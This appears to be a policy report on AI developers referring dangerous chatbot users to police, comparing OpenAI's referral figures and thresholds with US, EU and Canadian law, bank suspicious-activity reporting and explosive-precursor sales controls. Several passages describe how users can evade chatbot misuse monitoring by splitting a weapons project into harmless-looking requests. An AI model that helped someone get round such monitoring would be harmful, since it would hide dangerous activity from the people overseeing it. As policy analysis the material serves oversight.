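The wording of OpenAI's test for referring users to the police has hardly changed. In April, the company described it as "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", which is close to what it had told the Journal in February. The main difference is in what counts as evidence. A user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time, so referrals may increase despite the similar wording.

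Since July 2026, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account for violating its rules on violence (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits*, 2026). The Tumbler Ridge attacker was 17 at the time of the ban and lived with a mother who had a firearms licence. An alert at the time could have led her to lock up the guns or ask for help without a police visit. The alerts work only for families that have linked their accounts, and they don't cover adult users.

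Canada's online safety bill, Bill C-34, would create a Digital Safety Act and a Digital Safety Commission of Canada Act, according to Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026). The Canadian Press' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026) reports that the bill would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly" and would introduce protocols for crises involving self-harm, suicide or violence. One AI safety advocate told the agency that the bill's effectiveness would depend on how the details were worked out. For weapons cases, one such detail is whether a protocol designed for people in crisis would cover a user who shows no distress but has the means to build a weapon.

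### From a few dozen referrals to hundreds

The Wall Street Journal also reported that OpenAI had rarely contacted the police. According to Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, the company typically referred 15 to 30 cases a year. Staff at one meeting pushed for more referrals, while the legal team argued for users' privacy.

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter. At that rate it would make over 800 a year, between 27 and 53 times the earlier figure. The two figures may not be comparable, since the earlier one comes from a newspaper's sources and the later one from a company post. ChatGPT may also have gained users between the two, but user growth could hardly explain most of a rise that large.

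*OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that OpenAI's announcement did not state which countries or agencies received the reports, how many concerned a specific person, how many led to arrests, or how many there had been in earlier quarters. The announcement also gave no figure for weapons. The total does not show whether the additional referrals are as well founded as the earlier ones, weaker, or a mixture of both. If they are as well founded, OpenAI used to miss dozens of serious cases for each one it reported. If they are weaker, police forces now spend time on people who pose no danger.

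OpenAI wrote that the referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and linked to two news stories as support. One is about a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer whom the authorities accused of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss killing his young son and attacking police officers. OpenAI alerted the FBI, which alerted Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody. A court case may still establish what he intended, but his lawyer says the farmer is not guilty and complains that OpenAI gave investigators only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

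That complaint raises a practical problem for any referral. A question about how to hurt someone reads differently depending on whether the chatbot suggested the subject or the user asked after three refusals. If a company sends only the user's half of a conversation, the police have to guess at the rest, and the file doesn't show what the company's own product contributed.

The Brazilian case also can't be one of OpenAI's 200 third-quarter referrals, although it is presented alongside them. Rijo writes that the man was released on 13 August after 54 days in detention, so he must have been detained around 20 June. The referral therefore came before the third quarter began.

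The other story, from a Florida television station, is about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach. It may be the Florida case mentioned earlier, in which a woman was charged with a felony. Both stories suggest that some referrals lead the authorities to act. Neither involves someone who was building a weapon, and we don't know what would have happened in either case if OpenAI had not made a referral.

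Mistaken referrals are even harder to find. The closest thing to a documented example is the man whom Anthropic reported over apparent threats to its chief executive. The man said he had been joking. The police and the company have little reason to publicise a visit that found nothing, and the person visited may not want neighbours to know about it.

OpenAI has promised to publish more information in a Community Safety Report every six months. The first edition is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026. The company says it will include anonymised examples and "relevant data", but has not committed to publishing outcomes, bans or referrals by country. The report will start too late to cover the accounts that caused most of the controversy, because OpenAI dealt with all of them, or failed to report them, before July 2026.

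The October announcement also included measures short of a ban. ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation when a user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause an account after several such endings. According to *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026), all users will also get less detail about past attacks, including which weapons the attackers used and how they obtained them. These measures could reduce the number of cases that reach a reviewer, but they could also hide some, because a user whose chats keep ending may take the subject elsewhere before saying anything that would justify a report.

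### The poison and biological weapons cases

OpenAI decided not to report to the police the hundreds of people it banned for asking about poisons and biological weapons. The company said it does refer users whom it judges a credible danger in the real world. According to Pearl, it also said it could identify and disrupt attempts to obtain harmful biological information. Both statements can be true, and together they imply that OpenAI looked at several hundred people and judged none of them a credible danger.

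OpenAI had already published a rule for such cases in its 2025 post on biology, under which it might investigate a user further and, "in egregious cases", notify the police. "Egregious" describes how bad the conduct is, whereas the general test for violence depends on how soon someone may be hurt and how credible the threat is. A user who spent weeks working out how to spread a pathogen, without naming a victim or a date, could meet the first standard but not the second. OpenAI has not explained which test it applied in these cases.

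The timing may explain some of the silence. The questions began in the summer of 2025, when the Tumbler Ridge account also fell below OpenAI's threshold and the company was making a few dozen referrals a year at most. A curious teenager who asks once about ricin probably shouldn't be referred to the police, and most of the users may have been like that. But if, hypothetically, even 2% of 300 such users had kept returning with practical questions, a specialist should have assessed those six people. No real figures are public.

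The review that Solomon described would also not show whether OpenAI's new criteria make a difference to weapons cases or only to threats of ordinary violence. He spoke of sending cases to the Canadian police, but the people who asked about poisons were spread around the world. OpenAI could show the difference by applying the criteria to all of them and publishing only the result, for example that it had reported four out of 300, which would reveal nothing about any individual.

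### What other developers disclose

Anthropic has published more details of individual weapons cases than OpenAI, but fewer figures. It has disclosed, for example, that it passed on information about the virus researchers' platform and the Yemeni rocket builders. It does not appear to have published how many users it has reported to the police, or a standard as specific as OpenAI's for deciding when to report them.

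Google has for years published how many emergency requests for user data it receives from governments. Those requests start with an official who already suspects somebody, whereas a referral starts with the company. Google does not seem to have published how many Gemini users it has reported on its own initiative. OpenAI's transparency page likewise counts government requests but not OpenAI's own referrals to authorities.

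Child-safety reporting is much easier to follow. OpenAI made an average of about 63,000 child-safety reports a quarter in the first half of 2026, about 300 times the number of police referrals it made in the third quarter. Much of the difference is because software can recognise known images, and the law explains a good deal of the rest.

### What American law allows and requires

In the United States, the Stored Communications Act generally forbids companies that carry or store the public's communications from disclosing their contents. Congress wrote the act in 1986 with email and remote data processing in mind, and courts have not settled how it applies to chatbot conversations. A careful developer would probably assume it applies and look for an exception that allows disclosure.

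An exception for emergencies lets a provider give a governmental entity the contents of a communication if the provider believes in good faith that "an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury" requires disclosure without delay. The provider can be mistaken about the danger as long as its belief is sincere, and the exception doesn't require it to disclose anything.

The 2001 version of the exception required an "immediate" danger and a reasonable belief. In 2002, Congress removed "immediate" and replaced reasonable belief with good faith. OpenAI's requirement of an imminent risk is therefore somewhat stricter than the statute's wording. The exception is still hard to apply to slow weapons projects. A developer could argue that a half-finished pathogen is an emergency because nobody knows when it will be ready, but would have more trouble explaining why a project that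 had already lasted four months required disclosure without delay. Companies can also rely on users' consent, which is why their terms usually include a clause about legal disclosures.

The act's definition of a governmental entity covers only American ones. This may be why OpenAI sent the Brazilian case through the FBI, although the company has not given its reasons.

The act also requires the attorney general to tell Congress each year how many accounts the Justice Department received information about through emergency disclosures. The report must summarise the grounds for disclosure in investigations that closed without criminal charges. Few official records cover such referrals. The report leaves out disclosures to state and local police, who would handle most threats of ordinary violence. Congress also did not require a separate figure for AI developers. Legislators who wanted to know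 how often chatbot referrals are mistaken could extend this requirement without creating a new duty to report.

Child sexual abuse material is the exception to this voluntary system. An American provider that knows of apparent abuse material on its service must report it as soon as reasonably possible to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which passes reports to the police. The largest providers can be fined up to $850,000 the first time they knowingly fail to report and up to $1 million for a later failure. The law doesn't require providers to monitor users or search for the material.

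That duty works partly because the offence is well defined. Possessing the image is a crime whatever the owner meant to do with it, and a single clearing house receives the reports. Companies also share tools for finding the material. In *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, published in November 2026, OpenAI announced a new detection tool, guidance for developers and support for police investigators. By contrast, asking how a toxin affects nerve cells is usually not a crime. A weapons law that copied the wording of the child-safety statute would have to specify what a company must "know" before it reports, which is what reviewers find hardest to establish.

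### The constitutional limit on compelled searches

Congress had a legal reason, as well as a practical one, for not requiring companies to search. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the government and generally requires a warrant to read private messages, but it doesn't restrict a company that reads its customers' messages for its own purposes. If the government makes the company search, a court may treat the company as the government's agent, and evidence from the search could then be unusable at trial.

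A law can bring private searches under the Fourth Amendment without requiring them. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court considered federal rules under which railways tested their workers for drugs and alcohol. Some of the tests were optional for the railways, but the court held that the Fourth Amendment applied to them because the government had done so much to encourage them, although it found the tests reasonable. A statute that only encouraged AI developers to scan conversations for weapons work could face the same argument.

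Two later cases about abuse images show that the legal outcome can depend on who reads a message first. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's software recognised one image attached to an email, and the company forwarded the email to the national clearing house. An analyst there opened the email and all four attachments, three of which AOL had not examined. A federal appeals court held that the clearing house counted as part of the government and that opening the email was a search. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software matched four files, but no employee looked at them before the police did. Another appeals court held that the police needed a warrant. Courts elsewhere in the country have ruled the opposite way on similar facts.

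Under these rulings, human review of weapons referrals has legal as well as practical value. When a trained employee reads the conversation and sends only what they read, the police see only what a private person has already seen. If software automatically sends the account's entire history, a defendant could argue that officers made the first search when they opened it. A specialist public body of the kind some Canadians have proposed would face the same problem in the United States. Its scientists would want to read far more than the flagged messages and might need a warrant to do so.

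Requiring companies to report only what they have already found would be easier to defend in court, because the child-safety statute works that way, but it would still leave companies with an incentive not to look.

### Article 18 of the European Digital Services Act

Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act already requires a company that hosts information for its users to inform the authorities promptly when it becomes aware of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety. The crime may be past, present or "likely to take place". The company reports to the country concerned, which may be where the suspected crime takes place or where the suspect or victim lives. If it can't tell which country that is, it can report to Europol or to the country where it is established.

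This threshold is lower than OpenAI's because a suspicion is enough and the article doesn't require the danger to be imminent. A user who seemed to be making a poison for an unnamed victim could fall under Article 18 without meeting a test of imminent risk. But the suspicion has to be of a criminal offence, so a question from a novelist or a bored student would not qualify. Another article of the act prohibits governments from imposing a general duty on companies to monitor what users store, so Europe also requires reports without requiring searches.

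Lawyers can dispute whether the article covers chatbots. It applies to services that store information a user provides, at that user's request. A saved conversation arguably fits that description, and an uploaded file fits it more clearly. A temporary chat that the company deletes may not fit it. In its report under the act, Anthropic treats only some features of Claude as covered.

The dispute affects whether OpenAI had to report the poison cases. CybersecAsia writes that American law did not require it to, while The Decoder says more generally that the company had no legal obligation. The (more general) claim may be wrong if any of the users were in the European Union. That depends on whether ChatGPT was hosting their conversations and whether the reviewers suspected a crime. No regulator appears to have tested either point.

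Canada's private-sector privacy law is closer to the American exception than to the European duty, because it allows companies to report but doesn't require them to. A company can disclose personal information without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security. It can also go to a government institution on its own initiative if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the information relates to a crime that has happened or is about to happen. OpenAI could therefore probably have reported the Tumbler Ridge account lawfully in 2025 if its reviewers had believed that violence was coming.

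### Reporting incidents and reporting users

The AI Incident Reporting Act of June 2026, the American bill closest to this subject, would set a seven-day deadline for reporting dangerous capabilities and safety incidents. The most serious cases would reach congressional leaders within 48 hours, according to CybersecAsia. The article also describes an AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down systems that could cause a catastrophe, with penalties of up to $20 million a day. Neither measure, as CybersecAsia describes it, would require a developer to name a suspicious user.

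Suppose the law had required AI companies to report both incidents and users when ChatGPT was explaining poisons to hundreds of people. Under the duty to report incidents, OpenAI would have told the government that its model was giving accurate instructions, and officials could have pressed the company to fix it, but they would not have learned who had asked. Under the duty to report users, the police might have received some names while the model went on answering everyone else. Because incident reports address defective safeguards and user reports address dangerous individuals, a law that required only one would leave much of the other problem unsolved.

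When the bill appeared, California already had an incident-reporting law, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, signed in 2025. It gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which may be the police. The definition of a critical safety incident covers events such as injury resulting from the theft of a model or a developer's loss of control over one, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. A case where someone is banned for seeking help with a weapon would normally fall outside this definition, because nothing has gone wrong with the model and nobody has yet been hurt.

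If a user obtained workable instructions for a nerve agent and then mentioned a target, the developer would have a duty both to disclose the failed safeguard and to report the user. The two reports should probably go to different places. If legislators combined them in one form, too much personal data would end up in a safety database or too much weapons information in a police file. Engineers and officials need the prompts and answers to find the fault, but can usually do without the user's name. Police officers need the name at once, and a full technical account could slow them down or spread the instructions further.

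## What bank reports of suspicious activity show

American banks have had to file suspicious activity reports since 1996, and some people who want AI developers to report dangerous users cite the banks as a model. Banks also face a problem much like decomposition, because criminals split large sums into deposits that each look ordinary.

### How the American system works

Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, banks must report a customer's cash transactions whenever they total more than $10,000 in one business day, even if the customer used several branches or accounts (Accounting Today, *IRS-CI uses bank filings in nearly all investigations*).

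A suspicious activity report depends on the bank's judgement. According to eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, the online text of the federal rule, a bank must file one when a total of at least $5,000 is involved and it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" wrongdoing, such as money that comes from a crime or payments arranged to avoid the reporting rules. A payment also qualifies if it either has no apparent lawful purpose or is out of character for that customer, and the bank knows of no reasonable explanation for it.

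The bank has 30 days to file after it notices the facts, or 60 if it first needs to identify a suspect. In urgent cases it must also call the police immediately. It keeps the supporting records for five years and must not tell the customer about the report. The law protects the bank if the customer sues. This protection also covers voluntary reports about smaller sums and joint reports by several institutions, according to FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual that bank examiners use.

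Banks, casinos, money-transfer firms and others send their reports to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a unit of the US Treasury. According to FinCEN's review of the 2025 fiscal year (2026), 464 law-enforcement, regulatory and security agencies can search the resulting database. A detective can therefore find a report from a bank they would not have thought to contact.

### Structuring and split requests

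Structuring means splitting payments to stay below a reporting threshold. Someone with $27,000 in cash might avoid a $10,000 threshold by depositing $9,000 on each of three days. Takáts (2006) writes in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* that this weakness of fixed rules led the government to add suspicious activity reports. A bank that notices several deposits just under $10,000 can report the pattern. The government left "suspicious" vague so that criminals couldn't plan around it. OpenAI gets a similar benefit from keeping its enforcement thresholds secret.

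Structured deposits are easier to recognise than a split weapons project because simple software can total the deposits, while no similar calculation links a question about courier rules to one about a crowded square. Splitting cash is also a sign that the customer knows the reporting rule and wants to avoid it, whereas nearly everyone brings a long project to a chatbot in pieces. Even so, a restaurant that deposits $9,000 every night would look much like a criminal structuring deposits.

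A careful criminal could make each deposit at a different bank. FinCEN could connect the deposits if at least two of the banks filed reports, but a single $9,000 deposit may give none of them a reason to file. Pooling reports therefore works best when each part of a scheme looks at least slightly odd by itself. Banks can catch some of what this misses by sharing information before they file, under a provision known as section 314(b). In the 2025 fiscal year, 65,480 reports mentioned such sharing, only about 1.4% of all suspicious activity reports but up from the 48,223 that FinCEN counted a year earlier.

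Pooling can also combine what different kinds of businesses know. In August 2026, FinCEN published an analysis of 67,540 reports about suspected human smuggling. Money-transfer and similar firms filed about 97% of them, often because they couldn't verify how the sender and recipient knew each other, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). Banks filed about 3% of the reports, but these covered 61% of the suspicious money and described structuring and "funnel accounts", which collect deposits from many places. An AI developer and a DNA seller might likewise each know a different part of one weapons project.

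### What the reports produce and cost

Institutions filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in the 2025 fiscal year, up from 4.3 million three years earlier, along with 21.5 million reports of large cash transactions. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) gives 4.1 million for the calendar year. Much of the difference probably comes from follow-up and corrected reports, which Thomson Reuters says add about 20% to the official count.

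Takáts cites an old FinCEN estimate that a compliance officer needs between half an hour and three hours to complete a report. At that rate, completing 4.8 million reports would take roughly 1,300 to 8,000 full-time staff. These figures leave out the larger job of monitoring customers and investigating cases that the bank decides not to report.

According to FinCEN's review, about 20,000 of the year's suspicious activity reports, or about 0.4%, named people under investigation in five FBI programmes. The review does not give the total share of reports that investigators use, but that share is higher than 0.4%, because other agencies use the reports too and a report may become useful years later. Of the criminal investigations that the American tax authority opened that year, 11.7% began with a report from a bank or another business covered by the act.

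The harm to lawful customers is harder to measure. Takáts mentions that Bob Dole, a former Senate majority leader and presidential candidate, was the subject of a false money-laundering report. Some evidence on closed accounts comes from the cannabis trade, which many states allow but federal law has long prohibited. In about 13% of cannabis-related reports, the bank said it had ended its relationship with the customer, according to The Marijuana Herald's *FinCEN Releases Latest Cannabis Banking Data, Raising Questions Over Reporting Rules* (2025). In about 80%, the bank noted only that the customer was in the cannabis business and flagged nothing suspicious.

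Cannabis is too unusual to show how often banks drop other lawful customers. But a law that made AI developers report everyone who asked about certain pathogens would similarly put many virologists' names in a police database. The ban on telling customers about reports would make mistakes harder to correct. A bank that closes an account after filing a report can't tell the customer about the report, so the customer can't respond to it. A scientist banned by an AI developer under the same rule might never learn that the police had their name.

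### The crying-wolf model

Takáts modelled what happens when a government fines banks for failing to report money laundering, but not for reporting innocent customers. In the model, a bank monitors each transaction, gets an imperfect indication of whether it is laundering, and decides whether to report it. The government decides how hard to investigate, knowing only whether the bank filed a report and not how strongly the bank suspected laundering.

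To illustrate the incentive, suppose that 10 of every 1,000 transactions are laundering, and that the bank's monitoring correctly classifies 90% of laundering transactions and 90% of legitimate ones. The bank will rate 108 transactions as suspicious, nine of them laundering. If it reports only those 108, one report in 12 concerns a real crime. The other 892 transactions look ordinary, though one of them is laundering.

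Now suppose that the government uncovers 10% of the laundering that banks don't report, and that filing a report costs $100. If the bank leaves an ordinary-looking transaction unreported, its chance of a fine is 1/892 × 10%, or one in 8,920. Once the fine exceeds $892,000, the expected fine is more than $100, and reporting everything becomes cheaper. The government then receives 1,000 reports, ten of them about real crimes, and is no better informed than if it had received none.

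The fine can also be too small. If monitoring costs $5 per transaction, a bank facing a fine below about $18,000 does better by not monitoring. A sensible fine in this example therefore lies between $18,000 and $892,000. Takáts suggests lowering excessive fines or charging banks a fee for each report. A $200 fee would triple the cost of reporting and raise the upper limit to about $2.7 million.

Cheaper reporting lowers the upper limit, which would fall to about $9,000 if software cut the cost of a report to $1. Takáts warned in 2006 that technology could make over-reporting worse in this way, and Thomson Reuters now expects AI agents to cause a surge in reports. The model also implies that banks should face lower fines for failing to report more harmful crimes, because the government investigates those crimes harder and is more likely to catch a bank that didn't report one.

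In the United States, fines and reports both rose steeply in the early 2000s, while money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. This fits the model but is only weak evidence for it, because investigators may have had other reasons to bring fewer cases, such as a shift of attention to terrorism after 2001.

Evidence from Italy is less discouraging. In *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) compared banks' reports before and after inspections by the authorities. Inspected banks filed more reports, and the additional reports were not all low-quality. Pressure on banks can produce useful reports as well as defensive ones.

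How much banks over-report may also depend on what the government punishes. Wheeler (2026), in *Regulating tech companies like banks*, argues that FinCEN fines banks for inadequate monitoring programmes, not for missing a single launderer. In 2024 it fined TD Bank $1.3 billion because its programme was too weak for the risks it faced. Takáts had anticipated this argument and replied that examiners judge a programme by whether it caught transactions that later looked suspicious. A bank would still have a reason to over-report unless examiners judged it by what it could have known at the time.

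### Reports as a searchable database

The model's extreme result holds only if the government learns nothing from a report except that it exists. Real reports contain names, amounts and a written description of the activity, so an investigator can search for one person and ignore the other 4.8 million reports. In the tax authority's new criminal cases, 88.6% of the main subjects appeared in at least one filing, although few of the cases had begun with one. Agencies searched the database more than 63.9 million times during the year.

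These figures are good evidence that the database helps once somebody is already under suspicion, but they overstate how much. Two-thirds of the main subjects appeared in a report of a large cash transaction, which a bank files about any customer who handles enough cash. In FinCEN's survey of about 1,400 users, 92% said the data had supported existing investigations and 86% said they had used it to open new ones. FinCEN warns that low response rates may make the survey less useful.

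The American government is trying to get better information from banks. In April, FinCEN (2026) proposed to "fundamentally reform" the rules for banks' anti-money-laundering programmes. Treasury officials complained that existing systems too often measure success by the volume of policies and reports, according to JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper* (2026). Orrick's *FinCEN and banking regulators propose overhaul of BSA/AML framework* (2026) explains that the proposal would distinguish flaws in a programme's design from failures in running it.

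The consultancy K2 Integrity notes that the proposal does not cover changes to the reports themselves. In October, people were still debating whether the proposal would make supervision smarter or weaker (Haque, 2026, *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform*). FinCEN has abandoned a six-year-old plan to collect identifying data on smaller cross-border transfers, according to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*.

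### Copying the system for AI

Wheeler wants AI providers to follow the same rules as banks, which must monitor customers, cut off those who are clearly using accounts for crime, and report suspicious activity. The law also requires banks to know who their customers are. In November the FDIC (2026), which insures bank deposits, welcomed a proposal that would keep this duty but give banks more flexibility in these checks. An AI developer, by contrast, may have only a customer's email address and payment card. Pooling reports across companies would achieve little if the same person used a different false name at each one.

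A bank's knowledge of its customers also helps it decide what is unusual for them. It can see, for example, that a customer with a modest salary has received $80,000 from abroad. An AI developer has only what users write, and often can't tell whether someone asking about toxins is a toxicologist.

Banks also see far more crime than AI developers see weapons projects, so they have more examples to learn from. But they generally receive little feedback on the reports they file, according to *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (2022). Judging by FinCEN's figures, the system seems to work less well for rarer crimes that need little money. Bank and cash reports were linked to 47.6% of active investigations in the FBI's programme on organised crime and drugs, but only 15.1% in its international terrorism programme. An AI reporting system would have even fewer cases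 to learn from, so the authorities would need to tell developers which reports were useful.

Penalties for missed reports could easily cause AI developers to over-report. In the earlier example of 100 million users, software flagged 10,090 people, 90 of whom were seeking weapons. Human reviewers cut the list to 181 but mistakenly cleared nine of the 90. Suppose each report costs the developer $100, and it pays a penalty for every weapons seeker its reviewers clear. Reviewing the flags saves it about $991,000 in reporting costs but leads to nine penalties. If each penalty is more than about $110,000, the developer saves money by dismissing its reviewers and sending all 10,090 names to the police.

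A law could prevent this by requiring a qualified person to read and sign each report, which would work like the reporting fee in the crying-wolf model. Wheeler's approach of penalising only inadequate programmes would also help. But an examiner would need to know what an adequate programme for detecting weapons work looks like, and nobody has yet measured how much of that work any developer misses.

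de Mello Barreto (2025), in *Balancing Safety and Privacy*, considers how a record-keeping law modelled on the Bank Secrecy Act might survive a constitutional challenge. The Supreme Court upheld that act in 1974, partly because it covered specific categories of transactions and did not give the government direct access to records without legal process. Conversations with a chatbot can reveal much more about a person than bank records do, so courts might demand stronger protections. The essay suggests that software should scan only for listed signs of catastrophic misuse, that companies should delete records after a fixed period, and that the police should not be able to use the data to pursue other crimes.

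The limit on police use would address a serious objection to such a system. But a scan for listed signs would miss a project split into harmless requests, and early deletion would help anyone who worked slowly avoid detection. A law could instead let the developer's software read a user's whole history while strictly limiting what the company may send to the government.

Another proposal would have companies that rent out computing power do the checks. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) recommends that these companies verify the identity of customers who use a great deal of it, and that the government be able to make them report high-risk customers. By the paper's own account, this would miss smaller models, including some that raise concerns about biological and chemical weapons. It would also miss most people who ask a chatbot for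 weapons help, since that takes very little computing power.

Some parts of the banking system would suit AI better than a general duty to report. Banks report suspicions through a slow channel and emergencies by telephone. A similar arrangement would let a developer refer a user's months-long weapons project to specialists without claiming that an attack was imminent. Legal protection for joint reports would let two developers describe one person's activity together, even if neither had enough evidence alone.

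Under section 314(a), investigators with credible evidence against someone can also ask thousands of financial institutions, through FinCEN, whether that person has an account. In the 2025 fiscal year, their requests named 6,883 people and received 64,259 positive responses. If Congress authorised a similar system for AI, the police could ask developers whether they had banned a particular suspect for seeking weapons help. This would produce far fewer false alarms than screening every user, because each search would start with someone already under suspicion. However, it would not find a weapons seeker whom only the developer had noticed.

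## What controls on sales of explosive precursors show

Explosive precursors are chemicals with ordinary uses from which an explosive can be made. A shop that sells them sees a customer ask for something that a bomb-maker needs, whereas a bank sees only a customer's money, which could pay for almost anything. The European Union and the United Kingdom require these sellers to check some buyers and report suspicious ones, while the United States relies mainly on voluntary cooperation.

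### The European, British and American rules

*Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* classes certain chemicals as restricted or reportable. Members of the public may not buy, own or use restricted chemicals above a set concentration, but anyone may buy reportable ones. Sellers must report suspicious purchases of either kind, whatever the concentration.

The concentration limits let householders keep using weak products, which are much harder to turn into explosives. A country can license people to buy some of the stronger ones for up to three years at a time. Officials must consider why an applicant needs the chemical, whether a weaker product would do, how the applicant will store it, and any criminal convictions elsewhere in the Union. Applicants can appeal. The European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025) describes the rules in the 27 member states and Norway.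 Seventeen of these countries prohibit public access to restricted chemicals, and eight license access to at least some of them. The entries for Austria, Germany and Spain don't specify which approach they take.

Farmers, manufacturers and other professional users don't need a licence, but sellers must check the buyer's identity, record the business's details, ask what the chemical is for and judge whether that use fits the buyer's trade. Sellers that have checked a customer within the past year can skip these steps unless the new order differs significantly from earlier ones. Sellers must keep the records for 18 months.

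A seller may refuse a suspicious order, but must report it within 24 hours of deciding it is suspicious, even if no sale took place. An order is suspicious if there are "reasonable grounds" to suspect that someone intends to make explosives illegally. The seller doesn't need to know of a target or a date. Every country must have a contact point that accepts reports at any hour.

Online marketplaces must also detect and report suspicious purchases, although they don't have to check customers' identities themselves. The regulation imposes no general duty to monitor users, and a marketplace is not liable for a purchase it missed if its detection procedures were reasonable. This limit on liability resembles Wheeler's proposal to penalise AI companies only for inadequate programmes, and gives marketplaces less reason to protect themselves by reporting everything.

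The British system is similar but also covers poisons, under the Poisons Act 1972. According to the Home Office's *Supplying explosives precursors and poisons*, a seller must check the licence against the customer's photo ID and write each purchase in a table on the back of the licence. The next seller can see what the customer has bought elsewhere, so the licence works like a simple stateful monitor across shops. Business customers carry no such record, so each supplier knows only about its own sales to them.

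In England and Wales, a seller who fails to report a suspicious purchase can go to prison for up to three months. Stricter reporting rules and new duties for online marketplaces took effect in October 2023, according to ProtectUK, a British counter-terrorism site. The Home Office revised its guidance again in April 2026 because the requirements had changed for all substances the law covers.

The United States has no comparable federal system for shops. Its main chemical-security programme, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, covered sites that held dangerous chemicals until its legal authority expired on 28 July 2023. The House of Representatives had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage in the Senate (Axios, 2023). CISA, the federal agency that ran the programme, can no longer inspect sites, make them report their chemicals or enforce their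 security plans, according to its *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Authorization Inspections Fact Sheet*. Industry associations have pressed to revive the programme, according to the trade publication 3E, but Congress does not appear to have acted.

The federal chemical security programme that lapsed in 2023 mainly protected chemicals from theft and sabotage where they were stored, so its lapse probably changed little about sales in shops. CISA still offers chemical sites voluntary security advice. Its Bomb-Making Materials Awareness Program also encourages shops to train their staff and report worrying purchases to the police, but shops can decline to take part.

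### How a seller decides that a purchase is suspicious

European and British rules give sellers warning signs rather than a formula. The EU regulation lists signs such as an unusual quantity or combination of products, an implausible explanation, reluctance to show identification, and insistence on unusual payment methods, including large amounts of cash. The Home Office adds nervousness, unusual delivery requests, not knowing how to handle the product, and refusal to accept a weaker product.

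Most of these signs are weak by themselves, because plenty of honest people pay in cash and some are nervous around shop assistants. A mismatch between the order and its stated purpose is more useful, because a seller who knows the trade can test it. Someone who cleans stone for a living can say which product they normally use and why a weaker one wouldn't work. The Home Office's advice for doubtful cases is "If you’re not sure, report it", which makes missed cases less likely but gives the police more weak reports to read.

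Licensing also makes suspicious orders easier to notice. Suppose 10,000 ordinary customers and one bomb-maker ask for a strong product each year. A seller who knows nothing else about a customer has almost no reason to suspect them. Now suppose a licensing rule leads all but 99 of the ordinary customers to get a licence or buy something weaker. If the bomb-maker still tries to buy without a licence, they account for one in 100 unlicensed requests. The benefit disappears if the bomb-maker gets a licence or poses as a business.

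### Two cases from 2011

On 1 February 2011, a chemical supplier told the FBI about an order from Khalid Aldawsari, a Saudi student in Lubbock, Texas. According to the US Justice Department, Aldawsari had tried to get the chemical delivered to a freight company, which returned it and called the police. He falsely told the supplier that he was associated with a university and wanted the chemical for personal research off campus. Frustrated by questions about the order, he cancelled it and tried another company.

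The FBI put Aldawsari under surveillance and searched his flat. Agents found chemicals, equipment and a journal about his plans, and his emails contained possible targets. They arrested him about three weeks after the supplier's report, and a court later sentenced him to life in prison. The supplier had known little more than that one order had a poor explanation, and the FBI had the legal powers to find out the rest. Aldawsari had already bought other chemicals for the bomb in the December before the report, so the supplier's suspicion came late in his preparations.

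Anders Breivik killed 77 people in Norway on 22 July 2011, first with a bomb in Oslo and then in a shooting at a youth camp on Utøya. Months earlier, he had bought a small amount of a chemical from a Polish seller. Norwegian customs noticed the payment during an international operation to monitor trade in precursors, and gave the security service a list of several dozen names that included his. The purchase was lawful, and the service did not investigate him before the attack. He had a farming business, which gave him a believable reason to buy fertiliser.

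Norway's official inquiry concluded in 2012 that the security service could have become aware of Breivik if it had worked better and looked more widely, but the inquiry found no grounds for saying that the service could and should have prevented the attacks. Even a prompt check might have found only that he had a farm and had made a small, legal purchase.

In Texas, the supplier gave the FBI Aldawsari's name, his recent order and a reason to doubt his story. The Norwegian service received Breivik's name and a record of a payment, with little to distinguish him from everyone else on the list. An AI developer that refers a user should therefore explain what made its reviewers suspicious. But two cases can't show how often reports succeed, and a more careful buyer might have told the supplier a better story.

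### What evaluations found

The National Academies' *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018) is the main American study of these controls. The Department of Homeland Security commissioned it in 2016 while working on rules for a fertiliser that terrorists had used in bombs. The researchers ranked precursors by how useful they are for making explosives and how bomb-makers had used them. They placed ten chemicals in the top group, the first priority for policymakers (Medical Xpress, 2017). They called for more attention to retail and online sales and more federal support for voluntary measures. According to the specialist blog Chemical Facility Security News (2017), the study made six broad recommendations and proposed no quick fix.

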